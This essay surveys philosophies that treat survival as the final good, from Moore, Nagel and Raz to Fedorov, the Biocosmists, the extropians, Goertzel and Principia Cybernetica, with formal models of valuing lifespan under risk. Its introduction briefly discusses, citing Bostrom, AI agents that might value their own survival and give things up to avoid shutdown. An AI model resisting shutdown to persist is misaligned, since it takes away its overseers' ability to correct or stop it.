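# Survival as the final good: philosophies of persistence and what they imply for AI

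## What does it mean to treat survival as the final good?

Survival, or persistence, is the continued existence of some specified thing, such as a person, a species or a mind. Nearly everyone values it, and most people say they do so for the work, company and pleasure that a longer life allows. Some thinkers hold that continuing to exist is good in itself. A few hold the survival-only view, which is that nothing else is good in itself. Commentators often attribute this view to the extropians and the cosmists, futurist movements that hope to defeat death, but most members of these movements don't hold it.

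A thing has instrumental value when it helps to bring about something else, and it has final value, or is a final good, when it is good for its own sake. (Writers on AI usually speak of an agent's "terminal goals".) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good that their needs are met, and this may be good because it pleases them. Such a chain of answers eventually reaches something that is good for its own sake, and its goodness explains the goodness of everything earlier in the chain. Someone who holds the survival-only view thinks every such chain ends at survival.

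Older books mostly use "intrinsic" to mean "final", and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected to this in 1983. She argued that a thing has intrinsic value if its value comes from its own internal properties, and final value if it is valued as an end. Her example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which its owner may prize for its own sake because of the part it plays in her life. Similarly, a person might want to go on living for its own sake, but only if the life contains something worthwhile.

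The question has become practical because people now build artificial agents and have some say over their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that designers could make an agent that places no final value on its own survival, and his argument doesn't rule out one that values little else. What an agent would give up to avoid a shutdown depends partly on how much it values survival for its own sake, although an agent with quite different goals may also want to survive as a means to them.

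### Taking everything else away

G. E. Moore proposed in 1903 that we test for final value by imagining the thing existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good. For survival, the test has to be stricter than usual, because we must imagine away both what survival leads to and what it contains. The consequences are easy enough to remove, but someone who imagines living another ten years will, without noticing, fill those years with dinners and grandchildren and then credit their value to survival.

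In *The Neutrality of Life*, Lee describes an empty life, which has only neutral experiences of gray and no pleasure, pain, desires, knowledge or friends. If a century of that is better than nothing, then life itself is a good in addition to whatever fills it, but Lee thinks life itself is not a good.

The best-known statement of the opposite view is Nagel's *Death* (1970). Nagel wrote that what remains after we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse is "emphatically positive", so a life can be worth living even when the bad in it outweighs the good. This is a survival view up to a point, but Nagel attached the value to experience and denied that it belongs to mere organic survival. He thought almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now and dying twenty years later without waking. Someone who treats the organism's persistence as a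 final good has to prefer the coma. That preference is odd, and many people who call survival good in itself probably don't have it, because they value conscious life.

The test also separates the survival view from two opinions that are easy to mistake for it. One is that life is good because of what it contains. Raz (2001) defended this opinion in *The value of staying alive*, arguing that the worth of staying alive depends on the activities, relationships and experiences the extra time would hold, and that the time is worthless if they are. The other is that survival matters because every other good requires it. Raz accepted this too, calling life "a precondition of good" while denying that it is good unconditionally. People must be alive to hear music, but that doesn't settle whether life is worth anything without music or anything else to enjoy. Someone who values survival only as a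 precondition, or only for what life contains, has no reason to want the gray century, while someone who values survival as a final good does.

### What survives, and for whom

Anyone who calls survival the final good has to say what is supposed to survive, just as "taller" is incomplete until we say taller than what. The candidates include a person, a lineage, humanity, life as a whole, a pattern of organisation that could pass from one body to another, and existence itself (that there should be something rather than nothing).

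A person, a lineage, humanity and life as a whole do not always survive together. A mother who dies saving her children preserves her lineage but not herself. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) notes that an engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare distantly related animals, because pathogens cross less easily between genetically distant species. That pandemic would be the worst thing that could happen for someone whose final good is the survival of humanity, but it would hardly matter to someone whose final good is the survival of life.

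Even after we choose one thing that should survive, such as humanity, it may be unclear what counts as its survival. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of minds running on computers, descended from scans of human brains and psychologically much like ours. The human species has died out in this future, but Mogensen argues that whether humanity has died out depends on why one cared about its survival. People who want to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will look for likeness to present human beings, in body and mind, and may count very strange descendants as a loss. People who care about which values govern the future can accept descendants of any degree of strangeness, provided that they became strange for good reasons.

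Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, is closer to the conservers. He contrasts sustaining humanity because humanity itself has final value with sustaining it to maximise the number of happy lives. But he too saw that the biological species may be the wrong thing to sustain. *‘Humanity’*, a later paper on what the word refers to, discusses his case in which each human generation has to start from scratch, with no knowledge that anyone came before. Frick wrote that the species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. It is even harder to say what survival means for a person once anyone can copy a mind.

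The view also depends on whose survival counts. Suppose two shipwrecked people reach a plank that will hold one. If each agent's final good is their own survival, each has a reason to push the other off, and the view gives no way to settle the dispute. If the final good is survival in general, both rank the outcomes the same way, and one of them may have a reason to let go, for instance because the other is younger. The general version needs a rule for adding up survival. The rule might count how many things last, or how long any one of them lasts, and it must also settle whether a death followed by a birth is a loss.

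The two versions also differ in how much they claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, a villain. One can grant that being healthy is good for John, and that this needs no further explanation, while denying that it is good that John is healthy. In the same way, "my survival is good for me" doesn't entail "it is good that I survive". Lee's and Nagel's arguments are about what is good for the person whose life it is, while Frick's and Mogensen's are about what is good, not just good for someone.

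### One good among several

Many philosophers have accepted the modest claim that survival is a final good. William Frankena's long 1973 list of things that people have thought good for their own sake begins with life and also includes pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. Someone with a list like that can think other goods sometimes outweigh survival. She may give up five years of life for a cause, or refuse a treatment that would leave her alive and miserable, and still hold that the lost years had some value in themselves.

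Stronger positions leave less room for other goods. Survival might be the highest good, taking precedence over all others whenever they conflict, so that beauty and friendship matter only in choosing between options in which survival is equally secure. Or it might be the sole final good, so that beauty and friendship matter only as far as they help something survive. The usual example of a thinker with a single ultimate value is the novelist Ayn Rand, who chose life, though what she meant by "life" is disputed. Ole Martin Moen's *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* contrasts her view with those of philosophers who recognise several ultimate values. In practice, treating survival as the highest good leads to much the same choices as treating it as the sole good, because almost any choice slightly affects somebody's chances of survival, and on either view that slight effect is decisive.

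### Is more always better?

Thomas Nagel wrote that being alive is a good, and that Bach had more of it than Schubert simply because he lived longer. Bernard Williams disagreed in 1973. According to Neel Burton's *But Not for the Reason You Think*, Williams held that our desires, attachments and projects, rather than bare existence, give us reason to go on, and that immortality would therefore be undesirable.

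Lee writes the options as equations, where *t* is the length of a life in years and *V* is the value that life itself contributes, apart from its contents.

- *V = a × t*. Every year adds the same amount, without limit.
- *V = b*. Every life gets the same fixed amount, however long it lasts.
- *V = c × t / (t + n)*. Every year adds something, but less and less, and the total never exceeds *c*. The constant *n* is the length of life that earns half of the maximum.

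Lee finds problems with all of them. The linear equation makes an endless gray life better than an excellent life of any finite length, even 999,999,999,999,999 years. The fixed-amount equation gives a minute of agony as much credit, just for being life, as it gives 73 years, so an awful life can count as worth living if it is short enough. The levelling equation has a milder form of one problem or the other, depending on *n*, and Lee finds both at *n* = 73.

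Someone who thinks survival is the only good will not be embarrassed by the gray eternity, since she more or less believes it is preferable. But she can't accept the fixed amount, because if a longer life has no more value than a short one, nobody has a reason to keep going. That leaves her with the linear equation, a curve that levels off, or a cut-off after which she has had enough, and how she ought to gamble depends on which she chooses.

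### How to measure survival

Suppose option A lasts exactly 100 years, while option B has a 50% chance of ending at once and a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

| Measure | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected duration | 100 years | 500 years |
| Chance of lasting 50 years | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of lasting 500 years | 0% | 50% |

Two people can agree that survival is the only good, and on every fact about A and B, yet choose differently. B has the longer expected duration (each possible length multiplied by its probability, then added up). A has the better chance of still being there in 50 years, but B has the better chance of still being there in 500, so "make survival as likely as possible" doesn't settle the choice until someone specifies a date. On Lee's levelling curve, the choice depends on *n*. With *n* = 73 years, A is worth 0.58 of the maximum and B 0.47, but B overtakes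 A once *n* rises above 125 years.

Expected duration is the natural measure for anyone who thinks that every year counts the same, but it can favor gambles that lead to almost certain death. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describes a person with one year to live, who can swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise kills her immediately. That looks like a good trade. *Puzzles for Some* extends the case to more tickets. Two give a 0.999² chance of 100 years, three give a 0.999³ chance of 1,000 years, and so on. Each further ticket multiplies her expected lifespan by 9.99, so by that measure she should always take another. After 7,000 tickets, her chance of living through the day is below one in a thousand, even though she wanted above all to survive and every ticket was an improvement by her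 own measure. She can refuse at some point, but then she is turning down a tenfold gain to avoid a risk of one in a thousand, which is hard to reconcile with caring about every year equally.

Most real threats are less abrupt than a ticket, and for these the useful quantity is the hazard rate: the chance that something ceases to exist in a given period, given that it has lasted until then. Anders Sandberg applied it to the human species in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*. If the hazard is a constant *h* per period, the chance of lasting *t* periods is about *e*^(−*ht*). Life expectancy is the area under that curve, and the area comes to 1/*h*:

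expected duration ≈ 1/*h* periods

Something with a hazard of 1% a year lasts 100 years on average, and halving the hazard doubles that. Still, at 1% it has an even chance of ending within 69 years and a 37% chance of lasting more than 100.

The measures agree if the hazard is constant, because a lower *h* increases both the expected duration and the chance of reaching any date. They can disagree when something can accept danger now in return for safety later. Suppose it faces a hazard of 1% a year and could undergo a procedure that has a 50% chance of destroying it and otherwise cuts the hazard to 0.1%. The procedure raises its expected duration from 100 years to 500, but lowers its chance of lasting 50 years from 61% to 48%. Something trying to maximize its chance of surviving to a particular date should accept the procedure only if that date is more than about 77 years away.

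Sandberg also points out that if a hazard falls fast enough, there is a real chance of surviving for ever. If the risk is 10% in the first century and halves in each century after that, the chance of surviving for ever is about 81%. Expected duration is infinite in this case, but it would also be infinite if the chance were 1%, so a person who judges by expected duration alone has no reason to prefer an 81% chance to a 1% chance.

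## Do extropians and cosmists hold that survival is the final good?

The cosmists' and extropians' reputation for putting survival first probably comes from their hope of abolishing death. But people can want to abolish death for different reasons. They may think they owe life to the dead, that longer lives would leave more room for growth, or that survival is good whatever a life contains. We can use Moore's test to tell these reasons apart wherever a writer considered survival without the other things he valued, or those things without survival.

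### Fedorov's debt to the dead

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) was a Moscow librarian and a devout but very unusual Orthodox Christian, whose ideas later writers called Russian cosmism. He thought humanity had one job, which he called the common task. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nikolay Fyodorov* describes this task as regulating the forces of nature, defeating death and resurrecting our ancestors by scientific means. Fedorov meant this literally. Dobieszewski explains that he relied on a distinction between two Russian words that differ by one letter. *Voskresenie* is the resurrection God brings about for people, and *voskreshenie* is the raising of the dead, which God accomplishes through people's own work. Fedorov put *voskreshenie* at the center of his philosophy.

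Fedorov's reasons had to do with family. In passages translated in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, he wrote that each person is "a son of all the deceased fathers" and has a duty to them, and that "for the living immortality is impossible without the resurrection of the dead". The second statement makes more sense as a moral claim than a medical one, because people could presumably cure old age without resurrecting anyone. Fedorov thought that individuals could reach perfection only if everyone did, and people who kept the cure for themselves would have left most of their family dead.

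Chepurin and Dubilet argue in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (2023) that Fedorov refused to give the living any priority over the dead. He wrote his main work during the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century, and he came to see the whole earth as a cemetery. He described progress as each generation displacing the one before it and then judging it, and he called this "true hell". Someone whose final good is the survival of humanity has no reason to object to this, since the species has lasted so far by replacing the old with the young.

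Fedorov can't have been trying only to preserve the species or to maximise the number of immortal people. Two futures could have equal numbers of people, all immortal, but in one they have resurrected all their ancestors, and in the other they have left their ancestors dead and had more children instead. What Fedorov wrote about fathers implies that the second future is a betrayal.

What Fedorov wrote about hell shows that he did not think the survival of everyone who has ever lived was the only good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* quotes him as preferring "complete and universal salvation" to a salvation in which sinners suffer eternal torment and the righteous contemplate it eternally. Everyone goes on existing in both cases, so a person who thought survival was the only good would have to be indifferent between them.

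Fedorov also allowed that God might save people without their help. If the dead could live again without their descendants' work, their survival can't be the only reason for that work. He seems to have valued the work itself too, as an act of love that would unite the people who did it. The encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)* notes that he called his system "supramoralism" and based it on a "filial" morality, in which "we are all brothers according to love for the fathers". It is hard to say whether kinship or religious duty came first, because he thought Christianity required love of the fathers. Either way, his goal was a reunited human family, and everyone's survival was part of that goal.

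A duty to give people their lives back makes sense only if life is worth having, but that doesn't make survival good in itself. Raz, who thought that life has value only because of what fills it, could accept a duty to restore a life full of love and free of want, the kind of life Fedorov promised.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the rocket pioneer and probably the most famous Russian cosmist, argued that people would have to colonise space to make room for everyone who had ever lived, as ArtReview's *Russian Cosmism* (2018) reports. He also expected life in space to perfect the human race and bring immortality and a carefree existence. Immortality was one part of the perfected life he hoped for, so a miserable immortality would not have satisfied him.

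### The Biocosmists' right to live for ever

The Biocosmists came much closer to making survival the final good. The poets Alexander Svyatogor and Alexander Yaroslavsky brought this small group of revolutionary anarchists together in Moscow in December 1920. In their 1922 manifesto, they declared that the essential rights of man were the right to exist (in which they included immortality, resurrection and rejuvenation) and the freedom to move in cosmic space.

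Svyatogor also held that living for ever is good, which is a stronger claim than that people have a right to it, since people have rights to many things that they would be foolish to want. In *The Doctrine of the Fathers and Anarchism-Biocosmism*, Svyatogor (1922) wrote that "the supreme good is immortal life in the cosmos" and that the supreme evil is death. In *Our Affirmations*, a list of Biocosmist tenets that the journal *e-flux* published in English in 2015, he said that he and his comrades had raised the immortality of the individual and its life in the cosmos to "a goal in itself". He added that their ethical norms followed from this goal, so his description of it nearly matches the definition of a final good.

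Yet in the same 1922 essay, a paragraph after naming the supreme good, Svyatogor called immortality and space travel the maximal aim but not the ultimate one. They were "stages and means to an immeasurably great creativity". He probably valued immortality both for its own sake and as a means, which is not a contradiction. But if creativity is a further end, survival isn't the only good. He also wanted immortality for the individual "in the fullness of its physical and spiritual powers", so he would have seen little value in a century of diminished life.

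Svyatogor's other remarks leave it unclear whether he valued survival for its own sake. He wrote that all other goods "belong to life", which could mean that they are parts of life's value, or only that life is their precondition, as Raz held. He also blamed death for many other evils, including timidity, falsity, private ownership and the antagonism between classes. If death caused all of these, there would be good reason to abolish it even if survival had no value of its own.

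Svyatogor said that the Biocosmists had arrived at their ideas without knowing Fedorov's, and he mocked Fedorov's plan to gather the scattered atoms of the forefathers' bodies as crude and mechanical. Fedorov's thought centered on raising the dead, whereas Svyatogor put the immortality of living people first and space travel second, with resurrection "relegated to third place". He valued resurrection partly as insurance for immortal people who might die in accidents. This ordering fits a survival view much better than Fedorov's does, because people are raised so that they can go on living, whoever their descendants are.

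Svyatogor wanted humanity in general to survive, and not especially himself. He expected that death "probably awaits us", the movement's first messengers and warriors, and said that this didn't trouble him. He also argued that nobody would betray the new society for another goal, because its own goal was supreme. He thought force would be unnecessary once everyone was convinced, but in the meantime he defended the Soviet dictatorship and dismissed complaints about individual freedom as nonsensical. People who believe in a highest good usually treat rival goods this way, although Svyatogor would have said that victory over death was itself the supreme freedom. In 1937 the Soviet authorities arrested him and sentenced him to eight years in a labor camp, and nothing is known of him after that.

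### What the extropians wanted more of

The American lawyer Tom Bell, writing as Tom Morrow, coined the word "extropy" in the late 1980s during discussions with the philosopher Max More. More built a philosophy around it and revised a short statement of its principles for more than a decade. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Principles Of Extropy* preserves the summary from version 2.5. More published version 3.0 as *The Extropian Principles* (1998) and version 3.11 as *Principles of Extropy* (2003). The changes between versions are small but mostly go in one direction.

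| | Version 2.5 | Version 3.0 (1998) | Version 3.11 (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | "unlimited" | "indefinite" | "open-ended" |
| Expansion | "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end" | The same words | "Growing in healthy directions without bound" |
| Self-transformation | Moral, intellectual and physical self-improvement, with biological and neurological augmentation | Adds emotional and psychological refinement | Adds perpetual learning and "proactivity" |

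An unlimited lifespan has no end, while an indefinite or open-ended one has no fixed end, so More promised less in the later versions of his principles. In version 2.6, from 1995, he still listed "immortality" among the goals that technology should serve, alongside expanded intelligence and superior physical abilities. In 1998 he replaced this with "indefinite life spans". Space became less prominent in the 2003 summary, although More still expected life to spread beyond the Earth. Self-transformation became slightly more prominent with every revision.

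Extropians always put a longer life in the middle of a list of goals, after more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness and before the removal of limits on their development. Max More didn't say which of these he valued for their own sake, but he gave reasons for wanting long lives. In 1995 he wrote that extended lifespans "will foster wisdom and foresight" and restrain recklessness. By 1998 he had weakened "will" to "may". These reasons are instrumental, and someone who thought survival was the only good would not need them, because she would want a longer life even if it made her no wiser.

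More's writing about change and risk shows more clearly what he put first. Extropians, he said, choose "challenge over comfort, innovation over emulation, transformation over torpor". He accepted that experiments on oneself involve risk and wanted people to be free to judge the risks for themselves. Suppose an extropian is offered a treatment that would double her intelligence but not lengthen her life, and that has a 2% chance of killing her. The principles don't require her to refuse, but she would have to if survival were her only or highest good. A century in the gray would be pure torpor, and More would be unlikely to recommend it.

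He was also not attached to the survival of the human species in its current form. In 1998 he described humanity as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". An extropian could regard the disappearance of biological humans as a success, provided they had chosen to become something better.

### Can anyone maximise extropy?

If extropians wanted to increase extropy, and longevity is only part of it, then extropy may be their final good. More had been defining extropy as "a measure" of eight things: intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. In July 1996, Lyle Burkhead, a member of the extropians' mailing list, asked him what the units were and why anyone should want to increase all eight.

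In his reply, *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996), More conceded that "measure" might be the wrong word. He wrote that some components of extropy might be exactly measurable, but that overall "it is not a thing that can be measured scientifically". He had also shortened the list to six items, dropping "energy" because "vitality" already covered it and "experience" because it was too vague. He explained that vitality includes longevity, so length of life had become one part of one of the six items. The idea behind "experience", he said, was that people gain it through experimentation and longevity, and that it leads to wisdom and greater effectiveness, which again makes longevity a means.

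In December 1996, More took a firmer position in *The current definition of "extropy"*. He warned the list against "pseudo-precision" and called extropy a metaphor for the kinds of things extropians value and for perpetually overcoming human limits. He said people who wanted a technical term could use "negentropy", which already existed.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to maximise extropy. Suppose a person can have 1,000 more years of life at her present intelligence, or 200 more years at twice her present intelligence. (Suppose too that "twice" means something here, which is generous.) To choose, she needs a formula. One simple possibility is

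score = *a* × log(years) + *b* × log(intelligence)

where *a* and *b* say how much each component matters. The longer life scores higher if *b* is less than about 2.3 times *a*, and the more intelligent life scores higher if *b* is greater than that. But More never gave values for *a* and *b*, or suggested that there were any. His definition settles the matter only when one option is at least as good in every respect and better in some, and few interesting choices are like that. In all other cases whoever picks the weights is really making the decision. If she sets *b* to zero and leaves out everything else, she gets a survival-only view and can still call it extropy, although it would have little to do with what More wrote.

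The list of components also shrank, from eight items in 1995 to six in 1996, five in 1998 and four in 2003, by which time More had dropped information, diversity and opportunity. Someone who set out in 1995 to maximise extropy as he then defined it would have been pursuing things he later left out. Vitality was on every list, so longevity was presumably always included, but how much it counted towards the total is unknown.

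More would not have minded much, because he didn't think he was writing an objective to maximise. He told Burkhead that extropianism had never claimed to be a complete philosophy and was a set of attitudes and values. In 2003 he wrote that extropy is "only a metaphor representing all that contributes to our flourishing". Taken literally, this means that flourishing is the final good and extropy is whatever helps to produce it or is part of it. A long life would then matter as one part of flourishing and as a condition for more of it. I would not rely too heavily on a single sentence from a document that More intended to keep revising, but the rest of his principles fit it well.

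### Goertzel's joy, growth and choice

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel revived the name "cosmism" in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). He dedicated the book to Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-American computer scientist who died the year Goertzel finished it, and wrote that cosmists hope to abolish the "absurd horrors" of such deaths. In the comments on *What Is Cosmism?*, an early draft of one chapter, he told a reader that he felt great sympathy with the Russian cosmists. But his values differ from theirs. Fedorov thought of resurrection as a debt, while Goertzel's book includes it only as one of the marvels that future technology may make possible.

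Goertzel's three main values are joy, growth and choice, which he defined in another draft chapter, *Joy, Growth and Choice*. Joy is the feeling of increasing unity or togetherness. Growth is the creation of new patterns out of old ones. Choice requires individual minds, but he noted that joy and growth could exist in a cosmos without them. Survival isn't one of the three values, and he explicitly rejected mere persistence, writing, "I don't want stasis." He added that some old patterns may have to give way to new ones.

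Still, growth in Goertzel's sense requires some continuity, because a mind that vanishes and is replaced by a better one has not grown. Survival therefore has a place in one of his three values, but a limited one, since what has to continue is a process of change. Goertzel saw that growth and continuity could conflict, because a mind that insists on feeling like the same self at every step may have to develop more slowly than one that doesn't. He left each mind to decide how much growth to give up for continuity, which he could not have done if he held that survival was the highest good.

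In 2011 he considered adding the self as a fourth value, but decided in *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* that this was probably unnecessary, because selves are so useful for growth that a growing universe would keep them anyway. This is an instrumental argument for preserving selves, so it would give no reason to keep them if growth went better without them.

Goertzel's chapter on immortality also treats a long life mainly as an opportunity. He wrote that not dying appeals to cosmists "who want to keep growing, choosing and enjoying", and he thought imposing immortality on people who don't want it would be nearly as bad as imposing death on people who don't want to die. He wasn't sure how much death would be best for society. The death of a brilliant person wastes much knowledge, but old minds get stuck in their habits, and new ones may speed things up. He was confident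 that there is far too much death at present and called helping with life extension research one of the most important things anyone can do, though he judged even this by its effects on joy and growth.

Goertzel had also met futurists who were reluctant to do anything slightly dangerous, for fear of losing a potentially infinite future. One would expect this reasoning from people who try to maximise their expected lifespan, and he considered it unhealthy.

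Goertzel also has more basic doubts about personal survival. In an earlier essay, *The Illusion of Immortality and the Immortality of Illusions*, he imagined a "FutureBen" who lives for ten billion years, sheds his body and becomes vastly more intelligent. FutureBen then merges his life with that of a similar being who began as George W. Bush, until it is hard to tell the two apart. Goertzel asked what difference it would make that one of them had started out as him, and why he shouldn't just die and let other beings take his place. In the manifesto he wrote that even if some continuation of him existed in the far future, it might not identify itself as the same self.

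One answer Goertzel considered is that continuity of awareness is a primary value, "right along with awareness and life itself". He called this position respectable, and it is the nearest he came to a survival view. But he thought that the continuous self was an illusion constructed by the brain, and that wanting to overcome this illusion would be equally valid. Someone who valued growth and joy more than humanity as such might even regard immortality in human form as "a kind of second-rate booby prize". He wrote that he was interested in radical life extension largely because he wanted to stay around long enough, and grow enough, to find out more about such questions. He therefore valued survival mostly as a condition for other goods, and where it was part of the end, growth was what he wanted to continue.

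### The TESCREAL criticism

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, modern cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under one acronym. They argued that these movements have common roots in eugenics and share a vision of a technological utopia, and that this vision drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. They meant Goertzel's cosmism, so the criticism doesn't cover Fedorov.

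Gebru and Torres argue mostly about history and politics, but their objection that the utopia is for superior "posthumans" bears on survival. If they are right, people who assume that talk of defeating death is about preserving humanity have misunderstood it. The texts offer some support for this. More called humanity transitory, and Goertzel looked forward to minds far beyond the human. Neither treated the survival of the biological species as a final good.

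James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had replied to an earlier form of the criticism in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They objected that the acronym lumps together people with very different politics and values, and ignores a long tradition of futurism on the left. Their objection has merit on the question of final goods, because people who share an interest in long lives may want them for different reasons. Svyatogor and More both hoped to end involuntary death, but Svyatogor called immortal life the supreme good, while More included longevity in a list that he repeatedly shortened.

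The reply does not settle the worry about posthumans, since a movement can be politically diverse and still care little whether human beings survive. But neither More nor Goertzel wanted to force anyone to become posthuman, which counts against the worry. More opposed coercion and wrote in 2003 that individuals should be free to decide in what ways "to change or to stay the same". The convictions that Goertzel adapted from his fellow futurist Giulio Prisco include the expectation that some people will remain human. Neither man explained, however, what would protect those people from much more powerful posthuman neighbors.

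## Who says outright that survival is the highest value?

Most thinkers who rank survival as the highest value want something larger than the individual to last, such as life, evolution or everything that exists. Some would accept human extinction if that larger thing continued. Few are mainly concerned with each person living as long as possible.

### Minds that outlast their bodies

Valentin Turchin, to whom Goertzel dedicated his manifesto, is an exception because he wanted individual minds to survive. In 1989 he and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn wrote *The Cybernetic Manifesto* for Principia Cybernetica, a project to build a philosophy on evolution and on cybernetics, the study of control, communication and organisation. The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen wrote several of the project's other texts with them.

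Turchin and Joslyn started from the idea that a creature's goals form a hierarchy, with survival and reproduction at the top in animals. People can choose other supreme goals, which is why their religions and moral codes differ, but Turchin and Joslyn thought these all shared "the will to immortality". They saw this as the animal's will to live, extended in a creature that knows it will die.

They described three kinds of immortality that people might hope for. Metaphysical immortality is the survival of the soul, which they thought science was making harder to believe in. Creative immortality means living on through what one has contributed to history. Cybernetic immortality depends on the idea that a person is a form of organisation, which could survive even if all the matter in it changed. In Principia Cybernetica's *Cybernetic Immortality*, Turchin, Joslyn and Heylighen suggest how this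 could happen. A computer works with someone so closely that it learns to anticipate her every reaction, until the two have more or less merged. When her body dies, the computer carries on "as if nothing had happened". (Many people would say that she had died and left a good imitation behind.)

Turchin and Joslyn gave two reasons for wanting this. They thought it a great pity that people die with almost all of their ideas unrealised. They also thought destroying a brain was "an evolutionary absurdity". Natural selection tests genes by building bodies, and has to destroy old bodies to make room for new ones, but in human culture the new ideas come from brains, so destroying a brain wastes a source of variation. On these grounds, though, a person who had run out of ideas would have a weaker claim to survive, and neither reason would lead anyone to want the gray century.

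Turchin and Joslyn also expected the survivors to change. The immortals would join their nervous systems into "super-beings", and might come to differ from us as much as we differ from viruses. Joining would be voluntary, and probably only a small part of humanity would do it. They called everyone else "human plankton" and predicted that the super-beings would control the universe. Gebru and Torres's worry about posthumans fits this view better than anything in More or Goertzel.

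In their manifesto, Turchin and Joslyn hoped that cybernetic immortality would also replace the religious kind as a source of ultimate goals. They believed that great civilisations depend on great religions, and that modern society might degrade as religion declined. In Principia Cybernetica's *Ethics*, Heylighen and Turchin add that religions promised heaven to motivate people to obey their moral teachings. It is hard to see how cybernetic immortality could do the same, since a machine that preserves minds would work as well for a cruel person as for a kind one. The goal might still motivate people to do science, which Turchin and Joslyn thought it would require.

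### Evolution without end

Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin based a whole system of values on survival in Principia Cybernetica's *Evolutionary Values*, which they first wrote in 1993. Their derivation has four steps.

1. Natural selection keeps some things and eliminates others, so it has an implicit preference for what survives. Human values have to be consistent with it, and so "we take survival, in the most general sense, as the primary value".
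2. Living things also reproduce. The more general value is therefore fitness, the probability that our genes or memes (ideas and habits that spread from person to person) will still be around in future generations.
3. Competitors keep improving, and anything that stops innovating will sooner or later lose to them. Survival therefore requires constant growth.
4. The ultimate good is the continuation of evolution itself. This means avoiding extinction, and also constantly increasing our fitness, intelligence and mastery of the universe.

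The thing that is supposed to survive changes over the course of the argument. Parents who die after raising six children have done well by the second step's standard, though they haven't survived. If machines outcompeted and replaced humanity, evolution would continue, as the fourth step requires, but human genes would be gone. Growth also changes from only a means to survival in the third step to part of the ultimate good in the fourth.

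Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin said they would choose long-term survival over happiness if the two conflicted. They thought this would seldom happen, because selection shaped our feelings so that happiness is usually a sign of fitness. But if handing out opioids could make everybody perfectly happy now, and society could not last in that condition, they would refuse the drugs.

In *Ethics*, however, Heylighen and Turchin wrote that people are free to choose their own goals and that no natural law or absolute moral principle forbids suicide. But they added that people whose goals are incompatible with survival will disappear, and that those who want to avoid this "will have to do everything for maximising survival". This advice applies only to someone who already wants to survive, and even she may accept some risk to get other things she wants. Heylighen and Turchin also admitted they had no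 general way to reconcile the survival of individuals, societies and the planet, since what is best for a part is often not best for the whole.

The theologian Ralph Wendell Burhoe had looked for values in evolution two decades earlier, in the journal *Zygon*. His paper *Values via Science*, which he first gave as a talk in 1968, defined values as the goals that a system maintains. His simplest example was a thermostat. When the temperature falls too far, the heater "ought" to come on, and the mechanism turns it on. He regarded a living body as a network of such mechanisms whose combined goal is to maintain and advance life.

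In a second talk, *What Specifies the Values of the Man-Made Man?* (1971), Burhoe called life the "ultimate or intrinsic value". He meant the total living system, and said explicitly that no individual part of it was the supreme value. He argued that the species matters more than the individual because every organism is programmed to die and to leave varied offspring. Turchin accepted the same facts about evolution but concluded that human beings had reached a stage at which death no longer served a purpose.

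Burhoe was also unusually cautious about calling anything final. He imagined a father who wants a car to get his injured son to hospital, where a surgeon can save the boy's life. The father's reasons may stop at his son's life, but Burhoe thought this shows only where the father's analysis has stopped. People may later discover that something they took to be good in itself was a means to a higher good. Presumably the survival of the living system could also turn out to be such a means.

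The philosopher Clément Vidal writes in *The Beginning and the End* (2013) that it is "almost trivial" to say that survival is the ultimate good until someone specifies what should survive and for how long. He thinks these are the most important questions and that earlier writers left them open. His answer is that the evolutionary process should survive infinitely. He cites Principia Cybernetica for much the same conclusion, though its definition of the good doesn't include "infinite".

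Vidal chose such a long period because he wanted values that would apply before and after humanity. He wrote that traditional ethics draws on a few thousand years of experience and evolutionary ethics on millions, while the universe is 13.7 billion years old. He began with energy, which every living thing needs, and with the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald's rule that we should not waste it. By this rule, it is bad to kill, because killing destroys the organisation of trillions of cells, and it is also bad to let sunlight escape into space. Vidal quotes an estimate from 1985 that a person in an industrial country used about 20 kilowatts, while the Sun sent 81 million gigawatts per person into empty space, about four trillion times as much.

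He then described trade-offs that evolving things face, such as those between stability and adaptability or between competition and cooperation. He conceded that skill in handling these trade-offs can serve any purpose, good or bad. He looked for direction in long-run trends towards greater complexity and cooperation, and in the moral and intellectual development of individuals. He therefore seems to have wanted evolution to do more than continue. Bacteria that mutated for ever without becoming more complex would keep evolution going but show none of the progress he hoped for.

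The survival of particular people or of humanity matters much less in this scheme. Vidal asked what sense it makes to spend thousands of euros a day keeping a 95-year-old man alive in a coma. He expected people at a more advanced stage of moral development to feel somewhat detached from the human species, and saw no reason why humans should remain the most advanced form of life.

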